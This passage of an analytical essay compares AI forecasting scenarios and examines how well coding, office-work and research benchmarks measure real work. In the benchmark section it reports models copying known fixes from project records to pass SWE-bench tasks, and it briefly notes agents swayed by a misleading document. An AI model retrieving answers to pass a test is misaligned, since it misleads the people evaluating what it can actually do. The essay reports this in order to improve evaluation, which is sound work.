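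The survey's consistency checks support the broader meaning. Karger and colleagues required the three scenario probabilities to add up to 100%, and checked each person's overall forecast against their forecasts for the separate scenarios. These checks make sense only if the three scenarios cover every possibility. Respondents who forecast growth from the text alone may have left out the outcomes they considered worst for the economy.

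People read the slow scenario differently. A panelist who believed in 2025 that it had already arrived would have treated "slow" as stagnation, while the critic treated it as close to AGI. Another commenter found the claim that it had already arrived hard to believe, and suggested defining slow progress as no significant improvement since 2025 and asking separately what AI could already do. The FRI author replied that the team had tested versions with a section on current capabilities, but that such additions make a survey longer and can introduce new errors.

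A separate question would probably have been worth the extra time. Two panelists may both predict the moderate scenario for 2030, one because they expect five years of rapid improvement and the other because they believe AI is already close to that level. They would interpret the next new model very differently.

### The OECD's four paths

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes a scenario of the kind the critic wanted. It describes four paths on which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, although they are easier to use and more people use them. The paper compares this to passenger aircraft, which became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled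 off at about 500 knots.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adopts the same four paths. It lists possible causes of a stall, including diminishing returns from larger training runs, a shortage of computing resources, a large fall in investment, and a lack of new algorithms.

Hobbs and colleagues score each path on nine abilities, from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The stalling path's scores match the OECD's scores for AI in late 2024.

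| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | 2030 if progress slows | 2030 if progress continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Metacognition (judging one's own reasoning) and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 |
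| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the OECD's fastest main path, progress accelerates and AI matches people on most or all cognitive abilities, but robots still largely lag behind humans, except those built for a particular job. FRI's rapid scenario appears to require more advanced robotics, because its robots can work in any home and do the most demanding factory jobs.

The OECD's scale measures ability and has no equivalent of FRI's cost condition.

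The OECD paper deals with uneven progress by describing variants of each path. In one, Digital-Only AI, most mental abilities keep improving but the scores for physical manipulation and robotic intelligence stay at 2, much like the example of excellent software and poor household robots. Hobbs and colleagues class it as a variant of continuing progress, but its average score is 3.3, almost halfway between the averages for slowing (2.9) and continuing (3.7). Scores alone therefore don't settle which path is the best match, but a named variant at least shows the unevenness.

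A scenario in which progress stalls can quickly go out of date. Using information available up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues estimated that if progress stalled, AI in 2030 would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person four hours. That was about twice the length it could manage when they wrote. Their paper came out in February 2026, the same month as Claude Opus 4.6, which has a time horizon of about 12 hours. Progress could still stall before 2030, but at a higher level than the paper describes, at least in software.

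Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the paths, so the paths aren't forecasts. They conclude only that the evidence isn't strong enough to rule any of them out. Someone who gives acceleration a 2% chance and someone who gives it 40% could both accept this. A government can still use the paths to check whether its plans would work in each one.

### The UK government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also avoids probabilities. It describes five futures that differ in AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. The five futures use only three levels of capability: AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

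Futures with the same capability can therefore turn out very differently. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both have the lowest AI capability score. In Slow Burn, public opposition, legal liability and unreliable systems limit adoption, and AI adds little to economic growth. In Open Frontier, freely available models are nearly as good as the best private ones, more businesses use AI, and many more people lose their jobs. FRI's scenarios leave out adoption, so they would not distinguish between these futures.

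None of the five UK scenarios describes AI that stops improving in 2026, and the critic disliked the same omission in FRI's scenarios. The Government Office for Science explains that even the lowest capability score means systems "substantially more capable than those available today" (June 2026). In Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028. The omission matters less here than in FRI's survey because nobody has to divide 100% among the options, but a department that tested its plans only against these scenarios would not learn how the plans would fare if progress stopped now.

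Slow Burn also shows uneven progress. Its AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering, which is close to FRI's rapid scenario. Its robots do repetitive work in controlled places such as factories, and the Government Office for Science describes this in almost the same words that FRI uses in its slow scenario. FRI's panelists could reasonably disagree about which scenario best matches Slow Burn, even though the UK government uses it to represent slow progress.

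The five UK futures are not mutually exclusive. The real future could combine parts of several, or start as one and turn into another. That suits policy planning but not forecasting, since probabilities for overlapping futures need not add up to 100%. FRI needed options that respondents could choose between, so it made all five indicators advance together. Asking about each indicator separately would have avoided the weighting problem, but required five questions instead of one and produced no single forecast of general progress.

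## From a benchmark score to a claim about real work

FRI's scenario question names no benchmark. The panelists who judge it in December 2030 will probably know many benchmark scores, though, and will have to decide what those scores show about ordinary work. Suppose an AI system scores 80% on a programming benchmark. To conclude that AI can do "roughly half" of eight-hour freelance programming jobs, as the slow scenario requires, a panelist has to accept five premises:

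1. The score is correct.
2. The benchmark's tasks represent the work.
3. The scoring rule passes work that a client would accept and fails the rest.
4. The result holds outside the test.
5. Someone measured cost and reliability too.

If any of these is false, an AI that scores 80% might be able to do nearly all such jobs or hardly any. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

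### Errors in the score

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem began as a bug report or feature request that a programmer later resolved. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its changes pass tests it can't see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers checked 1,699 candidate problems for bad tests and unclear descriptions.

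Many flaws survived that check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% turned out to have serious flaws:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions.
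- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't request. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the problems it audited, but it audited only problems that a model kept failing. If the other problems are sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. That is 16%, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated. If those 82 problems were impossible to solve fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

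Models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce original fixes or exact details of some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Flawed tests lower the scores and leaked answers raise them, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than the published one.

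OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, as described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

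If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks, and all of them, would score 70%. At least ten points of the 80.3% must then come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Models can also look up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

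According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), the programming-tool company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix, rather than worked it out, in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor sealed the project records and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score would have fallen much further if the model had failed every problem whose fix it had retrieved, so it could evidently solve most of them without looking up the answer.

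OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new problems specifically for testing models. Keeping the problems private would make leaks less likely. Having qualified people attempt every problem under the same conditions as the AI would also help, since a problem none of them can solve is probably broken.

### Tasks that represent the work

Even a correct score on SWE-bench Verified would measure only repairs, often small ones, to existing Python software. It would not cover work such as the eight hours a freelancer might spend building a dentist's booking page from scratch.

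Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% used only readily available material. Such material can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. For example, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model that does well on these exams may still struggle with less convenient numbers. The review covers papers published up to 2024, before the two benchmarks of paid work discussed below appeared.

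Agreement between benchmarks provides some evidence about what they measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard checks. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and those results should be distinguishable from the results of tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If several programming benchmarks rank models similarly and a history quiz ranks them differently, the programming benchmarks probably measure some common skill.

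Several benchmarks could agree perfectly and all leave out the part of a freelance job where the programmer works out what the client wants. A claim about freelance work therefore needs a sample of freelance work, preferably drawn at random from a list of real jobs.

### Work that a client would accept

Software can pass its tests and still be unacceptable. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how often this happens. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. METR had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written changes for 95 problems. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they weren't told which were which.

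The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore treated 68% as the human standard, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

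METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually get comments and revise. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this evidence is weak. When the analysis includes only models that were the best available at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

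The human result also matters for reliability parity, because a panelist who required a 95% acceptance rate for an AI's changes would be asking for much more than the professionals achieved in the same review.

Partial credit can also make a score a poor guide to whether a client would accept the work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 professional tasks. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4% but has a pass rate of 45.9%, presumably because the score gives credit for unfinished work. Someone paying for a finished job will care more about the pass rate.

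The remedy is to let people who commission this kind of work judge it without knowing whether a human or an AI did it. The human and the AI should have the same chance to revise.

### Results outside the test

Benchmarks often supply information that a worker would normally have to find. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of office work. They cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

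A high score may also not lead to faster work. In early 2025, the best models could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves, yet a METR study from that period found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. METR suggests that this result is slightly less surprising because code can pass tests without satisfying maintainers.

A field trial would be the best check. Developers would finish their system before seeing the jobs. The system would then work from clients' ordinary instructions, with someone available to answer its questions.

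### Missing measurements of cost and reliability

A success rate alone can't show whether a system passes the parity test, and many benchmarks report little else. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

Fixing this is simple but expensive. Researchers would have to record the cost of every attempt, including failures, run each task several times, and collect the same data for professionals.

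### Two benchmarks of paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI) both compare AI's work with work by paid professionals, and their first results were very different.

For GDPval, OpenAI chose nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US economic output. Within them, it picked 44 mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The published comparison uses 220 of them. Other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabeled human and AI results, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The models were sometimes identifiable by their style, and Grok's results occasionally included its name.

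For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the categories of work on the freelance website Upwork, excluded those they couldn't test in a standard way, and bought samples of past work from freelancers in the rest. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240, including architectural plans, animated videos and product designs. Three evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's. The AI succeeds if most of them think that its result satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and that "a reasonable client" would accept it.

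| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical human time | 7 hours (mean) | 28.9 hours (mean), 11.5 hours (median) |
| Question for the judges | Which result is better? | Would a client accept this as the commissioned work? |
| Best first result | 47.6% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% of projects (Manus) |
| GPT-5's first result | 39.0% | 1.7% |

The RLI evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI's work becomes more complex.

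GDPval's figures here are for 2025 models, so they don't show how well current models would do. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results for RLI, with success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates this update to July 2026 and gives Fable 5's result as 16.1%, as does The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

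The Center for AI Safety also improved the harness, so some of the increase from 2.5% may not come from better models. Agents could use more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Both budgets are below the median human price of $200.

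The Center also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human decisions on older models, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents still do badly. The AI judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them, but forecasters can't use it to estimate how much work clients would accept.

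### Why the two results differ

Both scores are GPT-5's, so a difference between models can't explain the gap between 39.0% and 1.7%. The scoring rules don't explain it either, since GDPval's is in one way stricter: a usable report still loses if the professional's is better. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If that proportion is typical, GPT-5 produced something usable on roughly 80% of GDPval tasks, which would widen the gap.

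The kind of work probably explains most of the difference between the GDPval and RLI results. GDPval has many documents, slides and spreadsheets, while RLI has many projects that require video, 3D design or close visual checking. In the first RLI results, AI succeeded mostly at audio and image projects, report writing, data collection and simple web visualisations. Common failures included poor quality (45.6% of results), missing parts (35.7%) and corrupted or unusable files (17.6%).

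Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* offers another explanation: GDPval's instructions are detailed, while freelance clients' are underspecified. GDPval's experiment with shorter instructions partly supports this. But Mazeika and colleagues say that their briefs and input files contain enough information to complete each project, so vagueness is unlikely to account for most of the difference.

RLI's projects are also longer, but it isn't clear how much that matters. On GDPval, AI did worse on longer tasks, but in the newer RLI results, success didn't fall as human time increased. The Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons don't suit this mix of work. An AI that can write hours' worth of code in minutes may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly. The time a job takes a person therefore doesn't indicate how hard it is for AI unless the kind of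 job is also specified.

Neither benchmark can show whether AI has reached the programming milestone. RLI excludes back-end development, which is work on the parts of a website or app that users don't see, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their web-based platform. It also excludes projects that require talking to the client. GDPval covers work in 44 occupations, so its overall result could rise or fall without any change in AI's programming ability.

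### GDPval's cost and speed comparison

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time and money AI could save on GDPval tasks. A task took a professional 404 minutes on average and cost $361. Reviewing an AI's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86. The researchers had cost data only for OpenAI's models. The table shows how many times faster and cheaper each approach was than a professional working alone, so a number below 1 means using AI was slower or more expensive.

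| Approach | GPT-4o: speed | GPT-4o: cost | GPT-5: speed | GPT-5: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the AI's time and computing | 327 | 5,172 | 90 | 474 |
| Try once, review, and do the job by hand if the AI's work isn't good enough | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| Keep trying and reviewing until the AI succeeds | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1.39 | 1.63 |

A GPT-5 attempt costs less than a dollar, but a professional has to review each one and redo 61% of the jobs, so nearly all of the cost is still the professional's time. The average total is about $307 per job, which is $54 (15%) less than having the professional do the work without the model. Trying GPT-4o first would have cost the employer more than not using it.

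The most serious omission from these estimates is the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, or roughly 2% of all its attempts. If a reviewer missed one in five of these mistakes and each missed mistake cost about $15,000, the $54 saving would disappear. The comparison also ignores the time someone spends writing GDPval's unusually complete instructions. The last row assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success, although an AI may keep failing at the same job.

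Other omissions make AI look worse than it is. The calculation treats every professional's work as satisfactory and leaves out the cost of reviewing it. It also assumes the professional redoes AI work that was acceptable but not as good as a human's, and it doesn't account for reviewers getting faster with practice.

### A benchmark for the eight-hour software job

A benchmark could settle whether AI can do about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs, if its designers chose the jobs and the rules before testing any AI systems. One workable design would have five parts.

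The researchers draw 200 jobs at random from 2025 contracts on several freelance websites. Programmers logged between six and ten hours on each job, and the jobs include back-end work. The researchers add jobs that freelancers abandoned, if experienced programmers estimate that they would take about as long. They pay clients for permission to use the original files and messages, and they keep the jobs private. The year of the contracts matters because the market is changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, reports shifting demand for freelance services and larger budgets for AI-related projects. If clients stop hiring people for jobs that AI does easily, AI would look worse on a sample of later contracts than on the 2025 jobs. With 200 jobs, an estimate of 50% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

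For the human baseline, three experienced freelancers do each job separately, for normal pay and with the tools that were common in 2025. At $60 an hour, this costs about $288,000. The baseline includes their failures and unfinished jobs.

The AI can spend up to $480 on each attempt, the price of eight hours of a freelancer's time. This limit includes any retries and checking by its harness. Nobody can change the system after seeing the jobs.

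The AI attempts each job ten times from the beginning. If clients accept 90% of the freelancers' work, a job counts as one that AI can do when at least nine of the ten attempts are acceptable. An AI with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would meet that standard only about 1% of the time. The researchers can stop testing a job after two failures, which would save a great deal of money on jobs that the AI can't do. Ten attempts still leave some uncertainty. An AI with a true success rate of 90% would miss the standard about a quarter of the time, and one with a rate of 80% would meet it more than a third of the time. The researchers would need to correct for both errors when estimating the share of jobs that AI can do.

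To decide whether a result is accepted, three people who regularly commission software try it and vote on whether they would pay for it as delivered. They see human and AI work in random order, without labels. Automated tests can help them find faults but don't decide the vote. Freelancers and AI can both ask the client questions and make one round of revisions, with the AI's extra computing coming out of the same $480. Before the first run, the researchers also have to put a number on "roughly half", such as 45% of jobs. Otherwise, two panelists could disagree about whether a result of 42% reached the milestone.

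## Research and problem-solving

A test like that would give forecasters a direct answer about programming. Until someone runs one, forecasters have to judge AI's research and problem-solving from expert comparisons, company announcements and individual projects. This evidence often shows something about cost or quality, but seldom a system's failure rate.

### Literature reviews

In FRI's slow scenario, researchers can get a literature review on almost any topic, written at the level of a capable PhD student. The moderate and rapid scenarios describe systems that do the research themselves, but set no higher standard for reviews.

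AI has probably reached the slow scenario's level for short answers to research questions. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe a system that answers such questions in four steps:

1. It retrieves relevant passages from a collection of 45 million open-access papers and from online searches.
2. A second model ranks the passages, and the best ones go to a language model.
3. The language model drafts an answer, suggests up to three improvements, and searches again if something is missing.
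4. It checks that every claim that needs a citation has one.

PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote answers to 108 questions, taking an average of 56 minutes for each. Experts then compared these with AI answers. They preferred the answer from the search system OpenScholar 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o, and 51% of the time when it ran on a much smaller model. They preferred GPT-4o's answer without the search system only 32% of the time.

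OpenScholar's answers were also longer than the human ones. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that the two versions' answers averaged 706 and 1,447 words, compared with 424 for the human answers. To test whether length had swayed the experts, Asai and colleagues shortened 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about 333 words. The experts still rated the AI's answer as better or equal 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full-length answers, so length doesn't explain the result.

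The search system also eliminated invented sources. Without it, 79% of the papers GPT-4o cited in computer science and 95% of those it cited in biomedicine did not exist. The smaller OpenScholar model cited no invented papers. But a real paper may not support the claim it is cited for. On the 108 questions, the GPT-4o version scored 37.5 out of 100 on a combined measure of how relevant citations are and how well they support the claims, and the smaller model scored 42.8. These scores may be too low, because the method checks one sentence at a time and the right citation is sometimes in the next sentence. Asai and colleagues consider OpenScholar's citations about as accurate as the experts'.

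An answer cost $0.05 with GPT-4o and $0.003 with the smaller model. An expert earning $30 an hour would cost $28 for 56 minutes, at least 560 times as much.

But a few hundred words on one question is much less than a literature review. According to Nature Asia (2026), OpenScholar's developers emphasise that such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

Two studies of longer reviews reached nearly opposite results. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers compared anonymous drafts on topics they knew well. *DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) built a system specifically to write reviews and compared its output with published human reviews.

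| | LitReview Arena | DeepSurvey |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Nine general models and research agents | One specialised system |
| Judgments of AI against human reviews | 904 with a clear winner | 24 |
| Share in which experts preferred the AI's review | 23.0% | 83.3% |

Chance alone can't explain the gap. Even with only 24 judgments, the 95% interval for DeepSurvey's result runs from about 64% to 93%, if the judgments are independent.

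The ratings in Zhao and colleagues' study show where AI fell short. They use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings implies each one's chance of winning. On the usual Elo scale, GPT-5.2, the best AI system overall, would have these chances of beating a human draft:

| Criterion | GPT-5.2's implied chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Supporting claims with relevant citations | 46% |
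| Covering the literature | 29% |
| Organising the field | 26% |
| Suggesting further research | 19% |
| Overall usefulness | 22% |

GPT-5.2's drafts supported their claims nearly as well as the human drafts did, but they were much worse at explaining how the parts of a field fit together and which unanswered questions matter. Zhao and colleagues describe many of the AI drafts as closer to efficient bibliographies than to real syntheses.

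DeepSurvey's design addresses some of these weaknesses. It reads whole papers rather than abstracts, groups them by theme, compares them within and between groups, and examines the authors' code. It could therefore be better than the general systems. But Yang and colleagues were testing their own product. Experts in LitReview Arena rated SurveyForge, another specialised system, below human drafts, yet the AI judge in the DeepSurvey study gave it 8.07 out of 10, close to DeepSurvey's 8.34. If that small difference is right, the same experts would be unlikely to prefer DeepSurvey's drafts to human work five times out of six.

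AI judges may be weaker evidence than human experts here. When Zhao and colleagues had an AI model compare the drafts in their study, it rated GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490 and the human drafts 310, although the experts had ranked the human drafts first. Yang and colleagues, however, checked their AI judge against human experts and found that it agreed with the experts almost as often as the experts agreed with each other.

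Nearly all of DeepSurvey's citations referred to real papers, but they supported only 63% of the claims, and only 57% of the citations were relevant to the claims beside them. The same AI model wrote the reviews and judged the citations. The study gives no equivalent figures for a PhD student, who would also make some mistakes.

AI clearly achieves cost parity on literature reviews. The research agents in LitReview Arena used an average of about 122,000 tokens per review, which would cost $1.22 at $10 per million tokens. A PhD student who earns $30 an hour and spends two weeks on a review costs $2,400. A more thorough AI system that used 100 times as many tokens would still be far cheaper. FRI's rule leaves out the cost of checking the review, which would exceed the cost of computing. At five minutes each, checking 150 citations would take someone 12.5 hours and cost $375 at the same wage.

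AI has not been shown to write full reviews as reliably as people do. The studies report experts' preferences between reviews, but a researcher also needs to know how often a review is too poor to use. Experts in LitReview Arena could reject both drafts as unacceptable, but the 23.0% figure excludes those cases. The main study also covers only AI research, while FRI's milestone requires good reviews on almost any topic.

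Poor reviews can be hard to spot. For *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers asked Claude to choose the most relevant papers and write a 1,500-word review of them. The result seemed competent at first, but the researchers later selected the papers themselves and edited the text. They also point out that reading a review is not the same as having read the papers. Learning the field is often a large part of why a PhD student writes a review, but the parity test measures only the finished review.

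### New scientific results

In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new and workable solutions to research problems. In the moderate scenario, autonomous laboratories quickly improve solar cells or fusion components. In the rapid scenario, AI systems do years of research in months or days.

A company may announce a discovery by its AI system before anyone has verified the result. Even a verified result doesn't show that the system can produce others reliably, which the parity test requires.

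AI has advanced quickly in mathematics. In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote in *AI in 2030* that more computing had brought little improvement on some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem without help. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

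A Lean proof is excellent evidence that a result is correct. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and decide whether the theorem is new and interesting.

The number of manuscripts doesn't measure the model's reliability. If the model attempted 1,000 problems, it may have solved as many as 72% of them, but if it attempted 100,000, it solved fewer than 1%. The cost per result also depends on the failed attempts.

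A low success rate could be enough for reliability parity, because mathematicians also fail at most of the hard problems they try. Suppose specialists solve one in 20 problems of some kind after a month's work on each. A model that solves one in 10, for less than a month's salary per attempt, would pass the parity test. It would be useful as long as someone could cheaply identify the correct proofs.

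Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers turned out similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, since a system with a 70% success rate would still fail both about 9% of the time, but they do show that AI can complete the engineering without producing research that experts accept.

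*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of work on research agents, describes a similar weakness in AI reviewers. When agents reviewed 72 student research projects, they reliably caught technical, coding and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. In one set of tests, a single misleading document also changed agents' conclusions about half the time.

People are not very reliable at checking research either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a trial in which 522 human reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors. In another study, an agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a third check showed that both had made mistakes. A panelist therefore shouldn't treat journal acceptance as proof that an AI's result is right, or require AI reviewers to catch every error before calling them as reliable as humans.

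A correct result can also be weak evidence of what AI did. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed something useful, but the discovery isn't an example of AI compressing years of research into days, because people had already done years of the work.

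Laboratory research may be harder to speed up than mathematics. Epoch AI expected desk-based research to benefit most by 2030 and physical work to advance less. It noted that any drug approved through clinical trials by then would already have been in development in 2025. Some of that delay comes from regulation, which FRI tells forecasters to ignore in its scenarios. But researchers also have to wait to see whether a treatment works, however quickly AI designs it.

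In mathematics, AI has probably moved beyond the slow scenario's "rarely". The enzyme case and the two machine-learning papers don't show the same for other fields, and none of this evidence concerns autonomous laboratories that improve solar cells or fusion components. Neither cost parity nor reliability parity has been established for research in general, because showing either requires a record of failures as well as successes.

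### Freelance programming jobs

The thresholds for freelance programming are completing about half of eight-hour jobs (slow), completing almost all jobs of up to five days (moderate), and producing work that no human freelancer can surpass (rapid).

*SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang et al., 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark built from 1,488 freelance tasks that the company Expensify had posted on Upwork, with total payments of $1 million. In some tasks the AI had to write code, and in others it had to choose between freelancers' proposals, as a manager would. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about 26% of the coding tasks in the public set.

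That result is too old to show what current models can do, but the design is still relevant to FRI's milestone. Payments ranged from $50 for small repairs to $32,000 for new features, which is evidence that clients valued the work but doesn't establish which jobs would take eight hours. All the tasks came from one company's software, whereas freelancers work for many clients with very different systems. The AI's code was graded with automated tests rather than by clients.

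Newer models have probably reached cost parity with humans on many eight-hour jobs. GPT-6 Astra's attempts at long engineering tasks cost about $235 on average, while a freelancer who charges $60 an hour would cost $480 for eight hours. The freelancer would charge $2,400 for a five-day job, enough to pay for ten such attempts, although the model's attempts at longer jobs would probably cost more.

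Reliability parity is much less certain. METR's time horizons passed eight hours in early 2026, so AI may well complete half of all eight-hour jobs. But that average doesn't show that AI does any of them as dependably as a freelancer. The evidence for five-day jobs is weaker still, because they are longer than METR's tasks can reliably measure.

Some individual projects are far larger than either milestone. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI to port Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. But a port starts from a working version that the AI can copy, and most freelance jobs don't provide one.

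One success also gives little evidence of how often AI would succeed at similar projects. A system with a 5% chance of success could have succeeded on its first attempt, and people are more likely to publicise a successful port than an abandoned one. Sumner created Bun, so he was also unusually well placed to direct the work and notice mistakes. To apply the parity test, a forecaster would need the full computing bill, including failed attempts, and the hours people spent on guidance and repairs. Without these, the port is good evidence that AI can help an expert do a very large job, but weak evidence that a client could hand such a job to AI.

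### Customer service

In customer service, AI resolves most complaints in the slow scenario. In the moderate scenario, a company that wants to replace nearly all of its human team "can probably get away with it". In the rapid scenario, AI is at least as good as any human agent.

The moderate wording could imply a lower standard than reliability parity. A company whose customers have few alternatives might get away with worse service for years. If the parity test applies, AI has to resolve complaints as reliably as the people it replaces, even if customers would put up with less.

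Much of the best evidence concerns AI that helps human agents. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that access to an AI assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average. A person still handled every conversation, so the study doesn't show how many problems AI could resolve by itself.

Companies that use AI to deal with customers often report how many conversations it handles. The payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported a 25% drop in repeat enquiries, which is better evidence than the number of chats that the assistant was solving problems. But Klarna published these figures itself, and the assistant may have received the easier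 questions.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human. This reversal is evidence against replacing nearly all staff at that time, but the AI continued to handle many chats, so it isn't evidence that AI was unable to resolve simple complaints.

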